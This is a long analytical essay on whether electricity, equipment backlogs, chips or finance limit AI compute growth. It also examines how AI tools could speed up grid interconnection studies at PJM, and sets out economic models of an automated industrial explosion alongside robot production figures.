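On the IEA's projected electricity supply, AI computing power could not keep growing at its recent pace for more than a few years unless energy efficiency improved much faster. The stock of AI computing power has been doubling every seven months, which multiplies it by 3.3 each year, while Epoch AI estimates that leading AI chips become only about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If both trends continued and the whole stock improved as fast as the leading chips, AI's demand for power would multiply by 2.3 each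 year. Starting from an assumed 20 gigawatts (GW), it would reach about 600 GW after four years, more than the average power use of the United States.

### Turbines, transformers, lines and permits

Gas turbines are the usual way to add steady power quickly in the United States, but manufacturers have sold years of output in advance. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 GW of turbines. It planned to produce 20 GW a year from mid-2026, so a new customer would wait about four years.

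The power then has to pass through transformers, which change its voltage. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for a large power transformer, and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. Makers build many of them to order from special steel and copper windings, so a data centre often can't buy one from stock.

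Transmission lines take the longest to build. The IEA estimated that a new line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, while a data centre can open in two to three. If work on both starts at the same time, the data centre may be finished before the line that would supply it. The IEA judged that grid strains could delay about a fifth of planned data centres.

These waits overlap, so the longest one determines when a site gets power. A site close to an existing power plant and a line with spare capacity may need only a transformer and permission to connect, which makes such sites valuable. Permission depends on politics as well as on an interconnection study, which analyses how a large new user would affect the grid.

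### The Texas pause

Texas had been one of the easiest places in America to build a data centre. On 3 August 2026, its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to join the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid's operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more and halted its first group study of large users. *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026) reported that about 300 large data centres could face delays, while many other projects fell outside the order.

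Developers who build their own gas plants to avoid the grid need air-pollution permits. On 21 September, Abbott blocked this option too by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT finished its audit. FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* lists the information the auditors wanted, including each project's water use, noise, tax breaks and owners, and whether it would generate its own power.

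The agency resumed work on permits by 16 November. This ended only the second pause, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, although news reports announced that the freeze was over. By 28 November, nearly four months after ERCOT had stopped approving connections, there was still no public sign that it had resumed. The full audit was due on 10 December.

The audit also showed that a list of proposed projects is a poor guide to future demand. In August, ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 requests totalling 474 GW, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. About 90% of the requests were for data centres. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it conditionally placed only 66.4 GW in its top tier and put another 127.9 GW in a second tier. It excluded 302.2 GW from the group study. Growth in demand is still a real problem despite the duplicates and unlikely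 projects in the queue, because the top tier alone would raise the state's record demand by about 70% if every project in it went ahead.

Some projects have since moved forward. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* mentions an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. But Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt approvals until lawmakers passed stricter rules. According to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, both Democrats and Republicans had opposed projects over pollution and their effects on the grid and water.

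Such opposition forms a balancing loop, in which more data centres lead to more complaints and politicians respond by slowing construction. A pause of a few months makes little difference to a project that must wait years for a turbine, but it is expensive when the chips are already in the building and losing value.

### Whether electricity is really the main limit

In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in. For Microsoft at that time, powered buildings were therefore scarcer than chips. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A shortage of electricity could explain the delays, but so could late equipment or construction, and the cut was only 3% of planned spending.

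The opposing argument is that electricity is a small part of the cost of running a data centre. With the lifetimes used above, a data centre that draws 1 GW all year and costs an assumed $40 billion to build and equip loses about $5 billion of value a year. Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour adds about $0.5 billion. If the price of electricity tripled, the total annual cost would rise by only about a fifth. An owner who expects the data centre to earn a profit would rather pay three times the usual price than leave it idle for a year.

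Companies seem willing to pay for power generation. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes a $3.4 billion agreement by Anthropic for gas-fired generators. The Financial Times reported the agreement, but Reuters could not verify it. That is less than 5% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay under its purchase commitments and leases in the year to September 2027. Developers can also combine small gas engines, fuel cells, solar panels and batteries, which cost more than a large power plant but can be running sooner.

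Data centres could also get around the wait by cutting their electricity use at peak times. Power companies build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study, estimates that existing US power plants could supply about 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity at the busiest times. A data centre could do this by delaying a training run or switching to batteries. However, the estimate leaves out local transmission limits, so the spare power may not reach the sites that need it.

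Paying more for power equipment helps a single company more than it helps the whole industry. A rich AI developer can outbid a utility for a turbine, but the factory makes no more turbines that year, and the utility waits longer. Higher prices increase the supply of equipment only after manufacturers expand, though they can make power available sooner if other users consume less or owners bring idle equipment back into service. Electricity shortages are therefore unlikely to stop the leading companies from growing over the next two years, but they can make that growth slower, dirtier and more expensive. If computing demand keeps doubling every seven months, the total supply of power equipment will matter much more.

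### The United States and China

China adds generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States. Its National Energy Administration reported 3,890 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, about 540 GW (16.1%) more than a year earlier. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration counted 53 GW of new large-scale capacity in 2025, and developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026.

Capacity figures exaggerate the difference, because most of China's additions were solar panels and wind turbines, which produce well below their maximum over a year. But China's electricity use rose by about 500 TWh in 2025, more than all the world's data centres used in 2024. The country builds power plants and long-distance transmission lines ahead of demand, so a large data centre there is a small addition to a system already expanding quickly.

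The United States nevertheless keeps its lead in AI computing power because it has better access to chips. US export rules bar the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, though LaC News24 notes that those companies can still use such chips remotely. Cheap power can partly make up for less efficient chips, but it can't replace chips that Chinese companies can't buy. China's advantage in electricity would matter much more if its own chipmakers caught up.

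### Which limit binds first

On present evidence, the supply of finished computing capacity limits AI growth before money does. Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it first set, and the four large companies told investors to expect even higher spending in 2027. Microsoft trimmed its plan because capacity arrived late, while its free cash flow was still positive.

Advanced chips and memory are probably the tightest supply limit on AI growth worldwide over the next year or two. A company that can't get power in Texas can look for it in another state or country, or buy generators, but it has almost no other source for the most advanced chips. In crowded American regions, a grid connection can be the tighter limit, as Microsoft's unused chips suggest.

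Finance could become a tighter limit than chips or electricity in 2027. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1,163 billion that year, about $163 billion more than the cash their businesses bring in. If investors refuse to cover such a gap, companies will cancel orders where their contracts allow it. Chips and turbines will then be easier to get, but fewer buyers will be able to afford them.

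## What AI can speed up in grid engineering

AI could ease the electricity shortage that slows its own growth by helping engineers connect power plants sooner. The median American plant takes about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially, according to *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Software can do some of the work in those five years, but permits, factory backlogs and construction take up much of the time.

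### From application to operation

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. To connect a plant there, a developer must submit a signed study agreement, two deposits, technical data and proof that it controls the site (Nestel, *Cycle 01 Application*, 2026). PJM received 811 applications totalling 220 GW for the 2026 round (PJM, 2026). Staff checked each one, gave developers time to correct faults and then checked again (PJM, *Cycle Schedule Update*, June 2026). On 3 August, 14 weeks after the deadline, PJM reported that 715 projects totalling 201.5 GW had qualified for study, with gas making up about half of that capacity (PJM, *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, 2026).

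Engineers then carry out the interconnection study in three phases. They calculate how the plant would change the flow of power, whether circuit breakers could interrupt the current from a short circuit, and whether the grid would stay stable after a sudden fault. After each of the first two phases, developers decide whether to continue or withdraw. Every withdrawal changes the results for the remaining projects, so PJM updates its model and repeats the calculations. PJM's *Cycle Schedule Update* (Lauver, 2026) describes this process for an earlier batch, which had 270 projects in January and was scheduled to receive its second-phase results in June. PJM expects studies in the 2026 round to take one to two years, with contracts in 2028.

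The studies also identify new lines or transformers the grid would need, and PJM divides the cost among the projects that make them necessary. If a $40 million upgrade is needed to fix an overload, and two plants contribute to that overload in a ratio of three to one, they would pay $30 million and $10 million. If the larger plant withdraws, the overload may disappear, or the smaller plant may have to pay the whole cost and withdraw too.

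Once it knows the costs, the developer can sign a connection contract. It also needs permits from state and local authorities, and equipment that takes two to four years to arrive. Crews then build the plant while the local utility builds the upgrades. Utilities want several years even for simple upgrades, according to Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*. Before the plant begins commercial operation, engineers test the protective equipment, energise the connection and check how the plant behaves.

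POWER's *PJM's First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW* reports that PJM has processed 294 GW of projects since 2020 and that 74% of this capacity withdrew. Developers signed contracts for 103 GW. Of that, 23 GW is running, 26 GW withdrew after signing, and 54 GW needs nothing more from PJM, though much of it is late. Developers name permits as their greatest obstacle.

Jason Connell, PJM's vice president of planning, uses these figures to argue that PJM is not stopping plants from being built. He has an interest in that conclusion, and a developer that waits years for a study may lose its financing. Still, if studies were the main obstacle, PJM would not have 54 GW of approved plants waiting to operate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enhancing US Power Grid by using AI to Accelerate Permitting* also puts permits first among the causes of delay and the cost of connecting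 second.

The US interconnection queue held about 2,600 GW at the end of 2023, more than twice the capacity of all American power plants. Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* takes this figure from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which keeps the standard count. The laboratory counted about 2,300 GW at the end of 2024 and found that only about 13% of the capacity in applications filed between 2000 and 2019 was operating by then.

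### What a power-flow calculation solves

Electricity spreads over every available path, so a new plant can overload a line a hundred miles away. A power-flow calculation works out how much power each line would carry for a given set of plants and customers. Engineers represent the grid as nodes, such as substations, joined by lines. At each node, the power that plants put in minus the power that customers take out must equal the power that leaves along the lines. For node i,

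P_i = Σ_k V_i V_k [G_ik cos(θ_i − θ_k) + B_ik sin(θ_i − θ_k)]

where P_i is the net power put in at the node, V is voltage, and θ is the timing of the alternating current's cycle. G and B describe the electrical properties of the lines, and the sum covers node i and every node connected to it. A second equation of the same kind covers reactive power, which sustains the voltage. The software guesses the voltages and timings, measures how far each node is from balance, and corrects the guess until the errors are negligible.

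A three-node grid shows why the result matters. Three identical lines join A, B and C in a triangle, and each can carry 70 MW. A new plant at A sends 90 MW to a data centre at C. The route through B is twice as long as the direct one, so it carries half as much power, 30 MW compared with 60 MW. Every line is within its limit, but if a storm cuts the line between A and B, all 90 MW moves to the direct line and overloads it. Because of that risk, the developer must pay for a stronger line or accept a smaller connection.

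Planners have to check for such failures across the whole grid. PJM publishes models of the summer peak, the winter peak and periods of light demand. For a grid with 10,000 lines, transformers and generators, testing the loss of each one in all three models would take 30,000 calculations. There are also about 50 million possible pairs of failures, so engineers test only the pairs that look dangerous.

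If each calculation took one second, a single processor would finish the 30,000 cases in just over eight hours. Computing therefore takes up little of a study that lasts months. Engineers spend much of that time assembling the model, finding errors in the data, designing upgrades and waiting for developers to decide. Stability studies need far more computing because they simulate the moments after a fault in very short time steps.

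### Checking applications with HyperQ

PJM (2025) announced a multiyear collaboration with Google and Tapestry, a grid-software project owned by Google's parent company. The first product, HyperQ, uses AI to read applications and flag errors in details that engineers otherwise check by hand, such as land rights, financing, technical diagrams and ink signatures. According to a Latitude Media article that Google paid for, some applications run to 6,000 pages, and HyperQ does in minutes what usually takes weeks.

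gentic.news' *Google-Backed Tapestry Claims 811 Grid Apps Processed in Under an Hour* gives a more striking figure. This machine-written summary of a trade-press report attributes the claim to Tapestry, which disclosed no accuracy rate. PJM has confirmed that HyperQ picks out sections of documents for further review, but has not confirmed the time. In August it was still planning to evaluate the tool's effect.

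Even if the claim is correct, the whole application check took 14 weeks. HyperQ may have saved staff a lot of reading, but developers still had to correct their applications, and PJM had to check the corrections. Accuracy matters more than whether the first reading takes an hour or a day, because if HyperQ misses an error in a plant's technical data, engineers may discover it months later and have to repeat a study.

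### Automating the studies

Ordinary automation has probably saved more time than AI so far. *PJM Interconnection Queue Progress* (Bielak, 2025) reports that PJM cut its processing time by 60% after it automated more of the work and doubled its staff. A 60% cut makes the process 2.5 times faster. If doubling the staff doubled the speed, automation made the process another 1.25 times faster, and possibly more, because larger teams lose time to coordination. The paper lists AI as a tool for checking applications, while other software builds the grid model, divides upgrade costs and writes reports.

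MISO, a regional grid operator in the Midwest, used software called SUGAR to repeat a study that had taken nearly two years. SUGAR finished in 10 days with "largely similar results", according to a letter from a commissioner at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the national grid. pv magazine's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025) cites the letter. SUGAR solves the physical equations with better numerical methods, so the test is not evidence for learned models. The repeat probably also benefited from data that engineers had already collected and corrected, and "largely similar" leaves the size of any errors unclear.

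Tapestry makes comparable claims for its planning software. Crahan, its general manager, says the software speeds up simulations 30-fold, and Utility Dive reports her saying that planning tasks in Chile now take a few hours instead of several days. Tapestry measured both gains itself. At the same 2025 briefing, a PJM executive said it was too early to estimate how much time the partnership would save.

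Researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate power-flow results. After training on many solved cases, a network can predict the answer for a new one without working through the equations. In *CANOS* (2024), Piloto and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this method to a harder problem, in which the software must also choose the cheapest combination of plants to run. Their network took as little as 33–65 milliseconds, and its solutions cost within 1% of the true minimum on simulated grids with up to about 10,000 nodes. A solution with a small error in cost can still have a serious error on a particular line. For interconnection studies, such networks are most useful when there are too many cases to solve, such as all possible pairs of failures.

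AI agents could take over more of an engineer's work by setting up calculations as well as running them. In 2024, Jia, Cui and Hug tested a system in which language models wrote simulation code, ran it and used the error messages to correct it. By the researchers' own count, the system completed 93% of tasks in one software package and 97% in another. Without this support, general chatbots of the time completed fewer than 30% of the complex tasks. Newer models would probably do better, but these were short exercises, whereas an interconnection study requires hundreds of linked decisions.

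*Building a Prototype Agentic Artificial Intelligence Platform for Transmission Planning* (McGuinness, 2025) describes an assistant for these longer jobs that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded by power companies, is building. An engineer states the aim of a study, and a language model uses grid data, engineering standards and simulation software to set up the cases, run them and draft a report. In 2025 EPRI still had to adapt the prototype to full-sized grids and add safety checks, and it gave no error rate. At the same meeting, Google showed a general-purpose assistant that detected that the inverter in an application didn't match its datasheet. Google advised planners to ask AI to flag problems rather than approve applications.

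### When a learned model is wrong

A false alarm takes an engineer a few minutes to check, but a missed overload can lead PJM to approve a plant without the upgrade it needs. Operators may then discover the problem only when a line fails on a hot afternoon. The power moves to neighbouring lines, which can overload and switch off in turn. In 2003, faulty alarm software and an incomplete picture of the grid kept operators from seeing such a chain of failures in time, and about 50 million people in North America lost power. A learned model could mislead operators in the same way, though the 2003 software was not AI.

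High average accuracy gives only limited protection. If 300 of the 30,000 cases are dangerous and a neural network identifies 99% of those 300, it still marks three dangerous cases as safe. These may well be the unusual ones, because a network learns least about situations that are rare in its training data.

Engineers can check an individual prediction with little computation by putting the predicted voltages into the balance equations. If the power doesn't balance at some node, the prediction contains an error. A conventional solver can also start from the prediction and correct it, which keeps some of the speed without relying on the prediction to be accurate. Solvers sometimes fail to find an answer, but engineers can see when that happens.

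The solver can't detect errors in the grid model it is given. If an AI agent leaves out a plant, the equations may still balance but describe the wrong grid. The solver also can't find a dangerous case that the neural network discarded. Planners can reduce that risk by running every single-failure case conventionally, which is computationally feasible, and using the neural network only to rank pairs of failures.

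Control room operators find it hard to verify a black-box model's output before acting on it, according to CSIS. Operators surveyed by the International Energy Agency preferred software that advises them. 70% reported using AI to manage and plan equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as demand forecasting. This caution slows adoption, but acting on a wrong output could cause a blackout, which would cost far more than a few hours of computing.

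### Getting more from the existing grid

AI can help sooner by getting more use out of equipment that is already running. Operators must match supply to demand at every moment, so they forecast demand and hold plants in reserve in case the forecasts are wrong. PJM's record summer demand was 165 GW, so a 1% forecasting error at that peak would be 1.65 GW, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. CSIS expects AI to improve these forecasts by finding complicated links between demand, weather and people's habits. Solar and wind forecasts should improve too. At the EPRI meeting, Nvidia claimed that its AI could forecast sunlight 5,000 times faster than a conventional weather model. Faster models make it easier to update forecasts frequently, but operators also need to know how often the forecasts are wrong.

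Forecasts for the next decade have a different problem, because they depend on which proposed data centres companies actually build. PJM predicted in 2025 that its summer peak would rise by about 70 GW over 15 years, mostly because of data centres, and has since worked to avoid counting the same project twice. Planners can't use weather data to work out whether a company will go ahead with a project, so PJM needs contracts and deposits as evidence.

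Weather also affects how much power a line can carry. A wire heats up as current flows through it, and if it gets too hot it sags towards the ground. Its maximum current is

I = √[(cooling − solar heating) / R]

where R is the wire's electrical resistance, and cooling and solar heating are measured per metre of wire at its highest safe temperature. If wind raises the net cooling by 20%, the line can carry about 10% more current. Operators have traditionally assumed hot, still weather, which leaves capacity unused on most days.

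PJM Inside Lines reported in March 2026 that PJM had become the first regional operator to adjust its line limits for air temperature under a FERC rule. This adjustment doesn't require AI, but AI weather models could help operators account for local wind too, which often affects the limits more than temperature does, without a sensor on every span of wire. CSIS puts the cost of congested lines at more than $20 billion a year in the United States, because operators have to run expensive plants near customers when cheaper power can't reach them. More accurate line limits could recover some of that money and make room for more data centres, except where a transformer or the grid's stability sets the limit.

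After a storm, AI can help to predict damage, locate faults and decide where to send crews. Automatic switches, a simpler technology, already do part of this work by isolating the damaged section of the grid and supplying the rest from another direction. In 2014 the US Department of Energy reported that these switches had cut the total time customers were without power during an outage by up to 51%. AI has to improve on that result. AI can restore power to a data centre sooner, but crews still have to replace a fallen line.

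### How much of the five years AI could save

Amdahl's law gives a first estimate. If the stages follow one another and add up to five years, these are the savings:

| Change | Time saved | New total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove six weeks of application checks | 2% | about 4 years 11 months | 1.02 |
| Halve two years of studies | 20% | 4 years | 1.25 |
| Remove two years of studies entirely | 40% | 3 years | 1.67 |

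In practice some stages overlap, so speeding one up can save no time overall. Take a gas plant whose turbine arrives four years after the order and takes another year to install. If the developer orders the turbine on the day it applies for a connection, the plant needs five years whether the studies take two years or two weeks. If the developer waits for two years of studies to finish before ordering, the plant needs seven years, and halving the study time saves one year. Faster studies therefore help most when developers won't risk money on equipment before they know they can connect.

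Saving a year doesn't necessarily require AI. In November 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve a 12-month process for studying data centres and new power plants together. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, after a round of screening, PJM would do one full study instead of the present three. PJM expects the new process to be twice as fast, though it doesn't plan to accept applications until late November 2027. Faster software would make the timetable easier to meet, but most of the planned saving comes from changing the rules.

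PJM's earlier attempt at a fast track suggests how long the later stages take. PJM chose projects that were ready to build and moved them into a batch already under study, but did not expect them to come online until 2030 and 2031.

### How strongly the grid feeds back into AI

AI can help connect power plants to the grid, and data centres can use the extra power to run more AI. This feedback loop is weak at present. Plants that PJM has approved since 2020 have come into service at a little under 4 GW a year. If AI took a full year off every project, PJM would have about 4 GW more capacity at any given time than it would otherwise have. PJM expects data centres to add 30 GW to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030.

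The gain would also come only once. After the shift, PJM would still add a little under 4 GW a year unless factories and construction crews could deliver more. Any study time AI removes also leaves less for the next, better model to save.

Faster studies could have a larger effect if they showed developers where the grid has spare capacity before they apply. More projects might then reach construction, and the figure of 4 GW a year would be too low. But PJM has 54 GW of approved plants that are not yet operating, so the additional projects would probably soon meet the same shortages of permits, equipment and labour. To strengthen the loop much further, AI would have to increase the number of transformers, turbines and power lines that can be built each year.

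## Automated factories and how fast industry could double

A transformer maker that wants to double its output needs another factory and people to run it. It can buy the building and machines from other companies, which can expand too, but no company can produce more workers. Once everyone has a job, extra machines stand idle. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) says this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, while most of their investment only replaces worn-out equipment.

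Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, asks what would happen under full automation, when AI and robots could do all the mental and physical work that production needs. Robots could then run factories that make more robots, which could run more factories. Unlike the research loops in the growth models, this reinforcing loop needs no new inventions, because it works by copying existing factories.

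### An economy with two goods

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output and is not limited by labour. This is called the von Neumann growth rate. An imaginary economy that makes only steel and machines can illustrate the calculation.

Suppose one machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and one machine in a machine factory builds two new machines a year. Each new machine contains 10 tonnes of steel, and a tenth of all machines wear out every year. The economy starts with 150 machines. If 100 of them work in steel mills, they make 1,000 tonnes a year, enough for 100 new machines, and the other 50 can build that many. Fifteen of the new machines replace worn-out ones, and the other 85 increase the total by 57%.

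The same answer comes from counting the work in each new machine. It takes one machine-year in the mill and half a machine-year in the machine factory, or 1.5 in total, so

growth = 1/1.5 − 0.1 = 0.57 a year

If new machines start work as soon as they leave the factory, the stock doubles in 1.2 years.

Growth is fastest when the steel mills have twice as many machines as the machine factory. With 75 machines in each, the mills make steel for only 75 new machines, half the machine factory's capacity goes unused, and growth falls to 40%.

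Now suppose every machine needs an operator and only 150 people are available. Nobody can run the 85 extra machines, so growth stops. If a robot can be the operator, and building one takes 0.15 machine-years, then each new machine with its robot takes 1.65 machine-years. Growth resumes at 1/1.65 − 0.1, or 0.51 a year. This is slightly slower than if machines needed no operators, but the number of people no longer limits growth.

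### Binder's calculation

An input-output table allows the same calculation for a real economy. It lists what each industry buys from every other industry, such as the ore and electricity that go into a tonne of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

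In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series that he began publishing in 2026, Binder uses the US government's table for 2017, the latest available at full detail. It covers 398 kinds of goods and services, to which he adds robots and AI computing. Other government records show what machines and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. With roads, water systems and public power companies, the total comes to about $34 trillion. He then looks for the growth rate g that satisfies

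x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the yearly output of every good. Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces what wears out, and gBx is the addition to machines and buildings. Nothing is left over for households or exports.

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers. He also assumes that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can do the thinking of about 130 workers. The 130-worker figure relies on a 2020 estimate of the computing power of the human brain, whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. With factories running as they do now, g comes to 0.56 a year, so output would grow by 75% in a year and double in 1.2 years. The table shows how the result changes as he adds further costs cumulatively.

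| Cost added | Growth rate, current plant use | Doubling time | Growth rate, plants staffed day and night | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Twice the equipment for mines and wells | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
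| Consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots make little difference to the doubling time because they cost little compared with the factories around them. At $30 an hour, a robot would do $260,000 of work a year and earn back its price in six weeks. But the economy can't double in six weeks, because the new robots need new steel mills, power plants and machine tools, and most of the investment goes into those. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth at current plant use falls to 0.33 a year and the doubling time rises to 2.1 years. This is a larger effect than Binder suggests in his magazine article, where he says a tenfold increase would not matter much.

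Mining becomes more expensive as companies use up the best deposits. The average copper ore held about 2% copper in 1900 and holds about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy twice as large would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper, and one ten times as large would need 3.3 times as much. Manufacturers can often replace copper with aluminium, which is far more plentiful. Oil is the more serious problem, because building the machinery for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. With day-and-night staffing, switching entirely to solar power with four hours of battery storage lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.45, and switching to nuclear power lowers it to 0.50. The solar figure is optimistic, because a four-hour battery can't run a steel mill through the night.

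The faster an economy grows, the more growth it loses to construction delays. If output doubles every ten months, steel that sits in an unfinished factory for two years could have multiplied more than fivefold elsewhere. Materials arrive throughout construction, some just before the factory opens, so the average delay is about half the construction time. Binder's six-month allowance for buildings therefore implies about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

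Consumption reduces growth most. In the last row of the table, people consume roughly half of what the economy could reinvest. At current plant use, output then grows 26% a year, just below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest more than half to keep up with their rivals. There would also be enough demand for the extra goods, since giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

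The result is not specific to the United States. Binder repeated the calculation with less detailed data for 18 rich countries, leaving out the cost of robots. Apart from Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable, the growth rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. The comparison excludes China, which has the world's largest manufacturing sector.

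### Getting there from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, like the two-to-one split between steel and machines. Today's economy is far from that mix. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of American output to about 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%. Robots would make up only 1.4%.

Binder therefore modelled the transition with a simpler table of 71 industries, keeping households' consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small and resources can be diverted to them from other industries. Electricity takes longest because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less to divert into it, and because each new unit of output needs a lot of expensive equipment. Under his central assumptions, with plants staffed day and night, electricity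 output doubles in four to five years and again in about half that time. In one typical case, with half-year construction delays and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

The estimated doubling time applies only after full automation. Binder says that current AI systems are not close to it and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. Until machines can do the work, the calculation gives no reason to expect the economy to grow faster than it does now.

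The first doubling has a precedent in generating equipment. China's generating capacity grew by 16% in 2025, a rate that would double it in about 4.6 years, although most of the additions were solar panels and wind turbines. It would be new for the rest of heavy industry to keep up and for the pace to increase afterwards. Even this pace would be slow for AI developers, because the stock of AI computing power has been doubling every seven months. An industrial boom of this kind would therefore ease the shortage of electricity but not end it.

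### Three stages of automation

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a more gradual path in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In their first stage, AI directs human workers. A person wearing a camera and an earpiece could get advice at every step of an unfamiliar repair, while AI plans the work of the whole factory. They estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these changes would increase physical output roughly tenfold. *The industrial explosion*, a shorter summary post, suggests that the increase could take only a few years.

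The tenfold figure is probably too high. It multiplies the three gains as though they were independent, but good organisation is part of what makes the best workers productive. It also treats labour as the only limit. Ten times the output needs close to ten times the steel and electricity, which better instructions can't provide. US government statistics also show a smaller gap between factories. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and some of that advantage comes from location or pricing that AI couldn't copy.

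In the second stage, robots replace the workers and factories can reproduce themselves. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double in about a year at first. They base one estimate on American manufacturers, which own about $2 of buildings and equipment for every $1 of value they produce in a year. If these manufacturers produced only more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and running day and night under better management could halve that time. This is a cruder version of Binder's method, so their agreement adds little certainty to either estimate.

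Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate, whereas Binder assumes technology stays fixed. In many industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of output. If robot costs halve every three doublings, and the robot population takes a year to double at first, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. Nobody has reliable data of this kind for robots, and factories or mines might improve more slowly.

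The third stage depends on very small machines that build things molecule by molecule, a technology that nobody knows how to build. Davidson and Hadshar think that a machine economy might eventually double in days or weeks, because small things reproduce faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals prove that fast reproduction is possible, but they can't make steel or computer chips.

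### How many robots the world makes

Robot production shows how far the second stage is from starting. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimated robot output in 2025 and its doubling time over the previous three years.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | about 81,000 | 10 months |
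| Robotic arm | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drone | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoids, the smallest category, are growing fastest, but most buyers want them for research or publicity. Robotic arms, which already do useful work in factories, take eight years to double.

Gearboxes would be the first component to run short. A motor spins fast but weakly, and a precision gearbox at each joint turns that motion into enough force to lift a limb. The humanoid that Denain and Rivière took as typical needs six planetary gearboxes, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if robot makers bought them all. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many gearboxes. But gearboxes don't require the extreme precision of chipmaking, and Chinese manufacturers are expanding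 quickly.

Denain and Rivière imagined that robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though American companies could convert car plants in six to ten months. By the end of 2030, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year, and 5–10 million is plausible. These estimates assume that people still build and run the factories. If each robot could do the work of four people, as Binder assumes, making 10 million a year would add the equivalent of 40 million workers each year. That would transform manufacturing, but it would be a small addition to the billions of people who do physical work.

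Production in 2026 has roughly kept to the fast trend. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that the market researcher Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times Epoch AI's figure for 2025. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint forecasts more than 50,000 for the year.

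The counts depend on what qualifies as a humanoid. The Chinese company AgiBot leads the market partly because its total includes robots with a human-shaped upper body on wheels, which its rival Unitree argues shouldn't count. A second research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of the year, compared with Counterpoint's 22,000, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Smart Analytics Global expects half a million a year by 2030. Reaching that level from about 60,000 in 2026 would mean doubling every 16 months, much slower than the current pace.

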